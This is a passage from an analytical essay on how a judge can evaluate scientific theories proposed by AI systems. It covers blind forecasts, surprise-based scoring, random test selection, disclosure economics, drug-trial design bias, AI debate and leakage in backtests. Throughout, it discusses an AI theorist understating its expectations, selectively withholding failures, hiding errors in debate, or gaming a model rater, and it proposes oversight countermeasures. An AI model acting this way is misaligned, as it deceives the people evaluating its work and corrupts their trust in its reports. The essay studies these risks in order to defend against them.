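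A copy may also infer why it is being asked, since few people would ask about the order in which oaks die in one particular hollow unless a theory depended on it. If training has given the theorist a tendency to understate baselines, the copy shares it and may act on it once it recognises the situation. The judge can make this harder by mixing the question with many similar ones that no theory depends on. The judge could then detect a copy that understates everything by checking its answers to questions with known answers, while understating only the important ones would require the copy to guess which they were.

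The opposite problem arises if the copy knows too little. A theorist that has run experiments or reasoned at length may expect results that a fresh copy would not, and a panel of other models may know even less. A result could then be novel to the forecaster even though the theorist expected it, which is the problem the blind forecast was meant to solve.

### A test with hypotheses that can be checked

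Researchers can seldom check how well blind forecasts work, because they don't know which of a system's hypotheses are true. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) avoids this problem by using two subjects in which every hypothesis has a known answer. (An LLM is a large language model.) The first, NAS-Bench-201, is a table of how accurately each of 15,625 small neural networks classifies images from three collections. The networks share a basic unit with six connections and differ in which of five operations each connection carries. The second, HPOBench, is a table of 30,000 ways of setting up a different kind of network for three other tasks.

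Each hypothesis is that a change helps more, or less, under some condition than it does otherwise. For example, one might be that changing connection 2 to a particular operation helps less when connection 0 is empty. For NAS-Bench-201, Yang and Shi counted a hypothesis as true if the difference was at least two percentage points in the stated direction for all three image collections. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 were true. For HPOBench, 41 of 296 were true.

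The forecasters were three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Yang and Shi added later. Each model gave a forecast for every possible hypothesis without seeing which ones anyone had proposed. Yang and Shi measured each model's accuracy as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

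| Forecaster | NAS-Bench-201 | HPOBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

When a model proposed hypotheses, a panel of other models supplied the expectations. Yang and Shi averaged the panel's forecasts and corrected them against the known answers, so that, broadly, hypotheses with a corrected forecast of 30% were true about 30% of the time. A set of proposals then earned the score

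R = sum over the hypotheses of (1 if true, 0 if false) − (the panel's corrected probability)

A true hypothesis that the panel gave 30% adds 0.7 to the score, and a false one subtracts 0.3. A score above zero means the proposals were true more often than the panel expected.

In the main result, Sonnet scored 1.10 on average on NAS-Bench-201 when asked directly for ten hypotheses. An automated search for better instructions then found a two-step procedure in which Sonnet drafts 30 hypotheses and selects ten of them in a separate call. This raised the score to 2.87 and the share of true hypotheses from 79% to 83%. The selection mattered, since choosing ten at random from the same drafts scored only 1.32. The gain disappeared when Sonnet was told to select the ten most likely to be true.

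The instruction that worked told Sonnet to keep hypotheses that it thought at least 55% likely but expected other models to put below 50%. This is also a very good way for a theorist to impress a less informed judge. The panel knew a good deal, since it included Opus, but the instruction told Sonnet to look for places where it knew more. So the gain should shrink if we use Sonnet's own blind forecasts as the expectation, and it did, from 1.77 to 1.25.

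Even that figure is weak, because Sonnet repeatedly proposed the same hypotheses. The 240 hypotheses it selected in 24 runs included only 93 distinct ones, and about ten of those accounted for most of the gain. The largest contribution came from a false hypothesis that Sonnet often proposed when asked directly and avoided under the new procedure. The panel had given it a probability of 97%, and it missed the two-point threshold by 0.07 points for one image collection. When Yang and Shi allowed for the repetition, the 90% interval for the gain against the panel widened from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. They could no longer distinguish the gain against Sonnet's own blind forecasts from zero, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.19 in three comparisons.

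Sonnet did not obviously follow the instruction either. Its blind forecasts gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the hypotheses it selected, against 45% of those it rejected, yet 83% of the selected hypotheses were true. Among its own drafts, the forecasts separated true from false no better than chance. A judge relying on the blind copy to learn what Sonnet expected would have thought many of the selected hypotheses risky, although something in the selection step was picking out true ones. Yang and Shi could not tell whether Sonnet was using knowledge that did not show up in its answers to the blind questions.

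#### How much the panel has to know

The score depended heavily on which forecaster supplied the expectations. When asked directly for hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201, Opus scored 5.15 with Haiku as the only forecaster and 1.03 with GPT-6 Astra. The hypotheses were the same, so most of the apparent surprise came from Haiku's lack of knowledge. Yang and Shi recommend that a panel be at least as well informed as the proposing model, and that researchers publish the accuracy of every forecaster, including the proposing model.

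Yang and Shi found the same dependence when Opus could see the results of 100 small experiments before proposing anything. On NAS-Bench-201, this raised its score under every panel that included GPT-6 Astra and no others. Weaker panels already gave Opus so much credit for its prior knowledge that what it learned from the experiments made no clear difference. Yang and Shi treat this as a hypothesis because they noticed the pattern after the fact and had no panel of intermediate accuracy to test it with.

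Both tables are public, so they, or papers about them, may have been in the models' training data. If the whole panel has memorized a fact, the panel's forecasts will be high and the fact will earn little credit. But a model that has memorized more than the panel will earn credit for memorization. Yang and Shi could not rule this out, and say that a private table, or one published after the models' training, would settle the question.

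#### The question that produced a false gain

The wording of a forecasting question can make a result look more surprising than it was. At first, Yang and Shi asked the panel only for the probability that a change helps more under the stated condition. For a hypothesis that it helps less, they subtracted this from 100%, which wrongly included the chance of a negligible difference. If a forecaster gives 25% to "more", 5% to "less" and 70% to "no real difference", subtraction gives "less" a probability of 75% instead of 5%.

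On this measure, true hypotheses of "less" hardly ever counted as surprising, although they made up more than half of all true hypotheses. When Opus read experiments first, it happened to propose more hypotheses of "more", the kind that could count. Its average number of surprising true hypotheses on NAS-Bench-201 rose from 1.08 to 2.12 per run, almost entirely because of this shift in direction. The false gain passed three rounds of tests whose criteria Yang and Shi had fixed in advance. After an outside audit, they asked for all three probabilities, and the gain disappeared for three of the four combinations of Claude model and subject. The result for the fourth was inconclusive.

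A judge can make the same mistake with a theory. If he asks how likely it is that the hollow's oaks will die first, and assigns the remaining probability to the ridge's oaks dying first, he overlooks that all the oaks may die together or none may die. He should ask about every way the theory could be wrong.

#### The system that learned to please a rater

Yang and Shi also ran the automated search with a different goal, to raise the ratings Opus gave for novelty and quality. The resulting instructions banned the two kinds of hypothesis that were most often true, "because experts find them obvious". With these instructions, the ratings rose for every model on both subjects where Yang and Shi compared them, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68%. On HPOBench, for instance, the rating of Opus's own proposals rose from 8.17 to 9.96 out of 20, while the share that were true fell from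 90% to 42%.

The score for truth beyond the panel's expectations did not always detect this. For Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201, it rose by 0.88 and 1.04, although most of the new hypotheses were false. The panel had doubted those hypotheses too, so each false one lowered the score only slightly, and a few unlikely successes more than made up for them. Yang and Shi therefore count a higher score as an improvement only if the share of true hypotheses stays at or above 80% of its previous level. Requiring that the panel doubt a hypothesis beforehand is not enough if the theorist can make many guesses with almost no penalty for failures.

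These results come from one narrow kind of hypothesis, and the successful procedure comes from one model on one subject. The judge of a scientific theory also lacks the table of answers that let Yang and Shi correct the panel's forecasts. He can correct forecasts only against questions that someone has already settled.

### Measuring a model's belief before and after the evidence

One can ask a model the same yes-or-no question many times instead of asking it for a number. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. Before any analysis, the system asks a language model n times whether a hypothesis is true and counts the k times it answers "true". It represents the model's belief by the Beta distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), a standard curve for an uncertain probability. The system then tests the hypothesis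 on the data, shows the model the results, asks n more times and adds the new answers to the old counts.

Suppose the model answers "true" three times out of ten before the analysis and nine times out of ten afterwards. Its belief goes from Beta(4, 8), with an average of 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33, to Beta(13, 9), with an average of 13 ÷ 22 = 0.59. Agarwal and colleagues call the distance between the two distributions the Bayesian surprise, and they count a finding as surprising when the average crosses a threshold, usually one half, as it does here. The system then explores further around the hypotheses that led to surprises.

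The first round of questions is the useful part for a judge because it measures what the model expected before it saw the result. But a model that is 70% sure might answer "true" every time, and the counts would then overstate its confidence. A few questions also cannot show that an expectation was very low. With ten questions, the average cannot go below 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%, so showing a baseline of 1% would take about a hundred.

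Across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, the system found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that surprised the model than other search methods did with the same number of experiments. In a study with more than 500 hypotheses, about two-thirds of the findings that surprised the model also surprised experts. The experts could presumably have told the model the other third. If the model knew more than the experts, its own surprise would be a stricter test than theirs, because they would be surprised by things the model had expected.

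Nobody in this system trains the model to appear surprised. The search uses the surprises only to decide what to test next, so the model has no incentive to understate its expectations. A model trained to produce surprising findings would have that incentive, as does a theorist who gets credit for surprise.

Another weakness of the 2025 system was that it asked the model for its prior belief without telling it what the system had already found. Once income has been found to predict health in one dataset, it is not very surprising that wealth does too, but the system counted each such finding as a new discovery. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, corrected this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking what it expected.

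With this change, 53.5% of the former surprises disappeared. The total fell by only 37.5%, because new surprises appeared where the earlier results had suggested the wrong outcome. Experts in neuroscience and social science who saw the earlier findings agreed that those findings were relevant to 13 of 44 supposed surprises in one field and 8 of 32 in the other, so those hypotheses may not have been surprising.

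Rewarding the search using this better measure of surprise did not, on its own, help it find more surprises. Agarwal and colleagues also had to make it skip hypotheses that earlier results already answered and prefer those least like the ones it had tested. With both changes and a filter for near-duplicates, it produced about 30% more findings that were still surprising.

The same correction applies to blind forecasts of a theory's predictions. If an AI theorist has spent a month running experiments, a copy that knows only what the model learned in training will underestimate the chances of many of the theorist's predictions. The judge should give the copy the theorist's notes and results, with the theory taken out. That may be difficult, because a theorist's notes tend to be full of its theory, and the choice of experiments can reveal the theory even when the notes don't.

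### Whether the stated numbers mean what they say

A forecaster can rank hypotheses well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Yang and Shi's study covered 870 pairs of a change and a condition on NAS-Bench-201, and in 672 of them (77%) the change made no real difference in either direction. Haiku and Sonnet gave this outcome average probabilities of 70% and 68%, Opus gave it 47%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best at ranking, gave it only 24%. The models had to decide how large a difference counted, which may explain part of the gap. But even with the threshold halved to one point, the change made no difference in about 52% of the pairs.

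If the judge used GPT-6 Astra's numbers without correcting them, he would overrate the baseline of many predictions and give their successes too little weight. The model's ranking would still be useful once he had corrected the numbers. To correct them, he would collect its blind forecasts on questions in the same field that already have answers, preferably ones it cannot have seen in training, and count how often the results occurred. If results forecast at 20% occurred 40% of the time, he would use 0.4 in his ratio.

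Earlier research suggests that the judge should not skip this step. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and others which found that training on human feedback made language models' confidence less accurate. Yang and Shi report that the same study found that asking a model to state its confidence can work better than using the probabilities it gives to its next words. They also mention work from 2024 in which models' stated confidence was inaccurate on questions that need expert knowledge, the kind a judge of theories would ask.

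Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) test whether forecasts on logically related questions are consistent, which can be done before anyone knows the outcomes. For example, a copy that gives 70% to the hollow's oaks dying first and 60% to the ridge's contradicts itself. Such checks can show that the numbers are wrong, but a consistent forecaster can still understate a baseline. Agarwal and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which a model's stated beliefs changed substantially as text accumulated in its context. They also warn that their own measurements depend on the wording of the prompt and on how faithfully the model expresses uncertainty.

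Researchers would like to read a model's expectations from its internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than rely on its stated ones. One method is to record those numbers while the model processes questions with known answers, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize which patterns go with being right. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and others as finding that language models have internal states that correlate with uncertainty. In principle, a judge could apply such a probe while the theorist was writing down its predictions and compare the reading with the theorist's stated baseline.

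But the judge needs much more than a correlation with uncertainty. The probe would have to give the probability of the result if the theory were false, which the model may never have computed. It would also have to work when the model is proposing a theory and has a reason to understate that probability, although the researcher probably trained the probe on ordinary questions where the model had nothing to hide. And it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack. Agarwal and colleagues could only send text to the proprietary models they used, so they studied beliefs only through the models' answers. An AI company that appraises its own system's theories has that access, and could at least check whether a probe and a blind copy give similar baselines for the same predictions.

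## Who should choose the predictions to be tested?

If a judge cannot rely on a theorist's account of what she expected, he can try to take the choice of tests away from her. The drawback is that she often knows which tests would be most informative. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, argues that the freedom to choose tests is one reason why predictions are valuable, and calls this the argument from choice. A scientist who builds a theory around existing data has to take the data as they are, but she can choose which of the theory's predictions to check. Lipton expects her to pick predictions that, "if correct, will give maximum support" to her theory, because she wants to persuade other scientists. These might be predictions that she can check very precisely, or results that would be very improbable unless the theory were true. He adds that this shows only that predictions tend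 to be stronger evidence as a group, not that a particular observation would have counted for more if the scientist had predicted it.

Letting the theorist choose the predictions can produce much stronger evidence. Suppose a theory has 20 independent consequences. If the theory is false, four of them each have a 10% chance of occurring and the other 16 each have an 80% chance. If the theorist tests the four unlikely ones and all four occur, the likelihood ratio in favor of the theory is 10,000. A random draw of four tests includes none of the unlikely ones 38% of the time, and four successes then give a ratio of only about 2.4. The draw includes exactly one unlikely consequence 46% of the time, and four successes then give a ratio of about 20.

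But Lipton's scientist does not know which predictions will come true, and she addresses colleagues who can recognise strong evidence. A theorist who knows much more than the judge probably also knows her theory's weaknesses better than anyone, and she may have the least reason to tell him about them.

### Random draws, shortlists and rivals

The false theory in the earlier example has 20 checkable consequences, of which 12 hold and eight fail. If the judge has all 20 and picks which to test at random, instead of letting the theorist choose, the theory usually fails.

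| Tests drawn at random | Chance that the false theory passes them all | Likelihood ratio if it does | Probability of a theory that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 5.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 19.6 | 16.5% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 254 | 72% |

Ben, the judge who assumed a random choice, would have been right about the five successes if he had drawn the tests himself.

Lipton compares a theorist who does not know the data to a doctor in a double-blind drug trial. The doctor's hopes cannot affect his judgement of the patients' health because he doesn't know which of them received the drug, and the theorist cannot adjust her theory to fit results she doesn't know. Choosing the predictions at random protects the judge in the same way at a later stage, because the choice doesn't depend on which consequences hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Achinstein attributes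 the apparent advantage of prediction to the procedure scientists use to select the evidence.

Drawing predictions at random gives no protection if the theorist chooses the list they are drawn from. Suppose she lists ten consequences and the judge draws five of them to test. She can pick all ten from the 12 that hold, so the theory always passes. Requiring more than 12 helps, because she then has to include some that are false.

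| Length of her list | Failures she has to include | Chance that the false theory passes five random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 13 | 1 | 62% |
| 15 | 3 | 26% |
| 18 | 6 | 9% |
| 20 | 8 | 5.1% |

A rival who knows the results needs only one test, because he can name a consequence that fails. Even if he has seen only five of the 20 results, chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is a failure. One test of his choosing is then as likely to expose the theory as five tests drawn at random, which matters if each test is an expensive experiment.

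A rival's choice can also be unfair. Suppose a theory is true, but a faulty instrument would make two of its 20 tests give wrong results. Five tests chosen at random would all succeed 55% of the time, but a rival who knew about the instrument would choose one of the two bad tests. Something similar could have happened to Einstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three sets of measurements from the two eclipse expeditions of 1919. Two supported his theory and one, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to refute it. An opponent choosing the decisive set would have picked that one. The astronomers set it aside because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror, and philosophers still argue about whether they had good enough grounds.

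The judge should check why a theory failed a rival's test before rejecting it. If the theory passes, the judge has good evidence for it, provided the rival was well informed and wanted it to fail.

Neither method stops a theorist from choosing the theory itself with the tests in mind. Suppose each consequence of a false theory has a 60% chance of holding. About one false theory in 280 will have at least 18 true consequences out of 20. A theorist who can invent thousands of theories, and who knows the results, can put forward one of these, and it will pass five tests drawn at random from the 20 at least 55% of the time. In *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, Syrjänen (2022) makes a related point about science as a whole: when many scientists compete over a long period and make many attempts at a theory, some will make successful new predictions, and the link between success and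 truth is undependable. The judge should ask how many theories the theorist considered, and use more tests if the answer is large or unknown.

### Getting a full list of consequences

Real theories have endlessly many consequences, most of them trivial, and a theorist can use the trivial ones to weaken a random draw. If she adds 80 safe consequences to the list of 20, such as the prediction that a certain oak will have leaves in June, the list has 92 true items and eight false ones. The false theory then passes five random tests 65% of the time instead of 5.1%. She can also pad the list by splitting one safe consequence into many similar ones.

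The judge can remove most of the padding by getting blind forecasts for every prediction and striking out those the forecasters think are nearly certain to come true. The judge should also group predictions that are likely to succeed or fail together and draw only one from each group.

A judge can often list the cases a theory covers more easily than its consequences. For example, a forester judging a botanist's theory about which oaks die first can number every oak in the wood, ask the botanist what the theory predicts for each, and then pick oaks at random to check. The botanist cannot add easy cases, because the forester made the list. If the theory gives a formula, the judge can pick the input values at random. This method works well for theories that apply to many similar cases, but badly for a theory about a single event, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs.

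For other theories, the judge needs someone besides the theorist to work out the consequences, as Poisson did for Fresnel's theory. If the theorist is an AI system, the judge can give the written theory to several other models, which get no reward if the theory succeeds, and ask each to derive as many testable consequences as possible. The theory-generating system described earlier wrote the predictions for its own laws, and a judge could have compared them with predictions from other models. If three other models derive a consequence that the theorist left out, it is worth testing.

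The theorist must commit to her predictions before the draw. Otherwise she can respond to a failure as Adler did to Popper's awkward case, by explaining that the theory never implied the opposite. For each item, the judge can ask her to write down a predicted result or say that the theory implies nothing about it. She will probably give the second answer for some items because she expects the theory to get them wrong, so the judge should count those answers and have somebody else check her reasoning.

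Sometimes nobody chooses the test. Bode's Law was an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the sun. Douglas and Magnus note that it correctly gave the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, both discovered after astronomers had proposed the formula. In 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune, which was far from where the formula put the next planet. No supporter of the formula had selected Neptune as a test, but its discovery made the two earlier successes look like flukes.

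### What a judge can infer from silence

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost, including fuel. The customer should wonder about the comparisons the salesman left off the chart. Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed in 1981 that this kind of suspicion can force an informed person to reveal everything, if she can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

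Suppose the judge knows that a theory has 12, 16 or 20 true consequences, each with equal probability, and that the theorist knows the number and can prove it. If she always stayed silent, he would expect the average, 16, so a theorist with 20 would do better by proving it. Silence would then mean 12 or 16, with an average of 14, so a theorist with 16 would also do better by proving it. Only a theorist with 12 has nothing to gain by speaking, so the judge can infer from silence that she has 12, a result economists call unravelling.

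*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists the weak points in this argument that economists have studied. Disclosure may be costly, the person receiving the information may be naive, or he may not know whether the other person has any evidence. The last is the most serious here. Suppose the judge thinks a consequence has a 60% chance of holding, and the theorist says nothing about it. If he knows she has checked it, he can conclude that it failed. If there is only a 70% chance that she has checked it, her silence should lower his estimate from 60% to about 31%. If the chance is 20%, it should lower it only to about 55%. And if he has never thought of the consequence, he won't notice her silence at all, just as a listener who has never heard of gills won't notice that they were left out of an argument that whales are fish.

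A full list of consequences makes selective reporting visible even if the judge can run only a few tests, because he can ask the theorist about every item and treat missing answers with suspicion. If the theorist is an AI system, its developers can also record what it has read and which experiments it has run, which makes it harder for the system to claim that it doesn't know an answer.

Ali and colleagues study a different obstacle, which arises when the informed person gains nothing by being fully understood. If a buyer proves that an item is worth exactly £100 to her, the seller will charge £100 and she will gain nothing. Insurance customers can be in the same position. Ali and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions about such settings, voluntary disclosure can produce payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair that a designer could achieve by deciding in advance what information the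 seller receives. The possible outcomes range from full disclosure to none.

A strong result always helps a theorist who only wants the judge to believe her, so she is not in the buyer's position. She may be in that position if she also wants to sell her knowledge, because a judge who has all her observations may no longer need her. The judge would then have to reward full disclosure instead of relying on suspicion alone.

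The judge can also limit which predictions the theorist may choose. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, model a person who can prove some, but not all, of what she knows. They show that restricting which facts she may disclose can make her disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions.

For example, suppose a theory is equally likely to be true or false. Each of its results is favourable with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.5 if it is false. The theorist can show the judge only one result, and the judge accepts the theory if that result is favourable.

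| How the theorist picks the result | Chance the judge accepts a true theory | Chance he accepts a false theory | Chance he decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule names the result before she has seen any | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| She picks the better of two | 99% | 75% | 62% |
| She picks the best of ten | almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

When the theorist has ten results to choose from, she almost always has a favourable one, so the judge's verdict is little better than chance. The rule for choosing predictions works because whoever writes it does not know the results.

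### Why a second informed party helps

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts show that a decision-maker who hears from only one informed party has to know enough to be suspicious in the right way, but may not need to be sophisticated if he hears from two with opposed interests. Whenever he leans towards a mistake, one of them gains by correcting him and can do so by proving the relevant fact. In the 20-consequence example, the theorist announces five successes and the rival points to a failure, so the judge learns of it without having had to suspect anything.

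A judge who lets a rival choose the predictions relies on the rival having the relevant facts, being able to prove them, and wanting to disclose them. Two theorists who compete for the same prize will probably expose each other's failures. But if both benefit when the judge thinks well of their field, neither may mention a result that embarrasses it. Two copies of one AI system have much the same knowledge, but if their developers have trained both to win approval for theories, the judge cannot assume that one will try to refute the other. He has to reward one copy for finding failures in the other's theory, and check the failures it reports.

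A second theorist also helps in the opposite case, where the first theorist knows nothing. Economists have proved several theorems about tests meant to separate informed experts from ignorant ones. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni's *Falsifiability* (2011) models someone who hires a possible expert to produce a theory and pays her according to how it fares against data. They prove that requiring only that the theory be falsifiable cannot distinguish an informed expert from an ignorant one who acts strategically.

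In a simple version, a wood has 100 oaks and the forester demands a theory that rules out at least five of them as the next to die. Someone who knows nothing about trees can rule out five at random. Her theory is falsifiable, but whichever oak dies next, there is only a 5% chance that its death will refute the theory.

The general theorems extend this trick to far more complicated tests, so long as the test is very likely to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities. The proof treats testing as a game against an opponent who chooses how the world works. If the opponent picks at random among several possible worlds, the expert could pass by announcing the probabilities that result from the random pick. A standard theorem about two-player games then shows that she has a single random method of choosing theories that will probably pass whatever the opponent does. This method may be impossible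 to compute in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni also show that some other contracts, which rely on refuting theories in a different way, can still separate the two kinds of expert.

The theorist in these theorems passes the judge's test by hedging, but the theorist with the 12 true consequences passes because she knows which ones to announce. The judge can detect hedging by comparing two experts. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify her unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same. The test favours the expert who gave the higher probability to what happened.

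The reason is short. Let p(x) be the probability that the informed expert gives to a set of data x, and q(x) the probability that the ignorant one gives. Since the data really do occur with probability p(x), the average value of q(x) ÷ p(x) is

sum over x of p(x) × q(x) ÷ p(x) = sum over x of q(x) ≤ 1

The ignorant expert therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of beating the informed one by a factor of 20, however she randomises. If the informed expert gives oak 17 a 40% chance of dying next and the ignorant one gives every oak 1%, the death of oak 17 favours the informed expert by 40 to 1.

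Comparing the theorists' predictions shows who forecasts better but not whose explanation is true. If both theorists already know the data, they will do equally well, and the judge will learn nothing about their theories.

### How drug companies choose their comparisons

Drug trials are an example of a well-informed party designing its own tests. A company that wants to sell a drug usually has results from laboratory work and small early trials when it decides which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with, and at what dose.

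In *Equipoise, Design Bias, and Randomized Controlled Trials* (2004), James Fries and Eswar Krishnan examined abstracts accepted for the 2001 meeting of the American College of Rheumatology. They selected those that reported randomised trials, acknowledged a company sponsor and measured clinical outcomes. All 45 favoured the sponsor's drug, so a reader could have predicted every result from the sponsor's name. Even if each trial had a 90% chance of favouring the sponsor's drug, all 45 would do so less than 1% of the time.

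Fries and Krishnan thought that companies' failure to publish bad results could explain only part of this. They proposed that the main cause was "design bias", meaning that companies use extensive early data to design trials that are very likely to succeed. They saw some benefit in this, because it saves money and exposes fewer patients to treatments that don't work. Companies would also have a high success rate if they dropped their bad drugs early. The results may therefore have been correct for the questions tested, but less useful than they seemed for deciding which drug to prescribe.

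The effect of who chooses the comparison is easier to see when rival companies test the same drugs. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. Companies sponsored 33 of them, and 90% of those favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who paid, and a doctor who read only one company's trials could not have discovered the conflict. Possible sources of bias included the doses, the criteria for admitting patients, the statistical methods and the wording of the reports.

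Maria Elena Flacco and colleagues (2015) looked at a wider sample of 319 head-to-head trials published in 2011, 182 of them funded by companies. Of 57 company trials designed to show that one treatment was about as good as another, or no worse, 55 succeeded. Only three of the 182 were truly adversarial comparisons between rival companies' products. Companies can afford to test each other's drugs but seldom agree to a joint trial that one of them will lose.

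A review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, suggests that the overall effect is smaller than these samples imply. The review combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results for a treatment's effectiveness and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks on trial quality did not explain the difference. These checks assess whether researchers ran the trial properly, and a company can do that after choosing a weak competing treatment.

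A company that runs the test it chose has another opportunity to influence the result. Dellsén argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that people are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data to support a theory if scientists built the theory later to fit those data, because a scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make it come true. He thinks this advantage can outweigh those of prediction. A judge can reduce the risk by having someone else run the tests, whoever chooses them.

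### Debate between AI systems

When the theorist is an AI system, the obvious equally informed rival is another AI system. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than either. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one. As in the 20-consequence example, the rival only needs to show the judge one failure.

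In early experiments with language models, debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks. Debate usually beat a single adviser arguing for an answer, but when the debaters had no private text, results were mixed on whether it beat letting the judge answer alone. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

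In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 and climate change on which the judges already had opinions. Some human judges held mainstream beliefs and others were sceptical. Each judge discussed a claim either with two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or with a single adviser. Judges who heard a debate were 4% to 10% more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The gain reached 15.2% for mainstream judges on the COVID-19 claims. Debate improved accuracy by 4.7% for sceptical judges who had begun with the wrong view.

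In a second experiment, language models acted as judges. Models that the researchers told to imitate people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 59.8% for models without such instructions. The human judges were therefore wrong about 30% of the time, even with an equally informed opponent present. The researchers also already knew whether each claim was true, which they would not know for a new scientific theory. A debater defending a false new theory could appeal to results that neither the judge nor the researchers could readily check.

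Debate can also fail when the opponent knows that a claim is false but can't find the mistake. A dishonest debater can hide an error among so many steps that finding it would take far more computing than making the argument did. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a partial remedy. One system splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the stability of the argument, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. Nobody has shown that this result holds for disputes over scientific theories.

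A judge of scientific theories has an advantage over these judges because he doesn't have to rely on arguments alone. He can ask the opposing system to name the experiment that the theory is most likely to fail, and have somebody else run it. A system that suspects the theory is false but doesn't know which consequence fails can still help by estimating the probability that each one holds, so that the judge can test the least likely. He should also score these estimates, because a system that calls every consequence doubtful gives him no guidance.

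## Is an experiment that has not been run a risk for an AI?

A judge who suspects that an AI theorist already knows the results can require it to commit to a theory and its predictions before anybody runs the experiment. The AI then cannot have seen the result, but it may still be able to foresee it. Columbus ran almost no risk when he predicted the eclipse of 1504, because he had an almanac. An AI that has absorbed much of a field's literature may run similarly little risk when it predicts the results of new experiments in that field.

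### Has the AI seen the result?

New experiments are slow, so researchers who evaluate AI forecasters often use a backtest. They take questions whose answers are already known and try to restrict the model to information available at an earlier date. A judge of theories might do the same with experiments published last month. He would usually rely on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

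Developers publish a model's training cutoff to warn users that it may be out of date, but the model may still have information from after that date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. But later information can also reach a model because developers may train it on users' ratings collected after the cutoff, or mention recent news in its standing instructions. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as a safer limit.

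Neither date helps if the AI can search the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) took 393 settled forecasting questions and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page had major later information, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which showed that there had been none.

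Pages that contained major later information or the answer itself greatly improved a model's apparent skill. On 93 questions, its average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.11 with these pages and 0.24 with clean ones, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Filtering the results again helps but does not remove the problem. In an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter, *OracleProto* (2026) found that 137 still stated facts from after the cutoff. If leaks occur independently, a forecaster that reads 50 results has about an even chance of seeing at least one, although many of these facts will be irrelevant to the question. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead.

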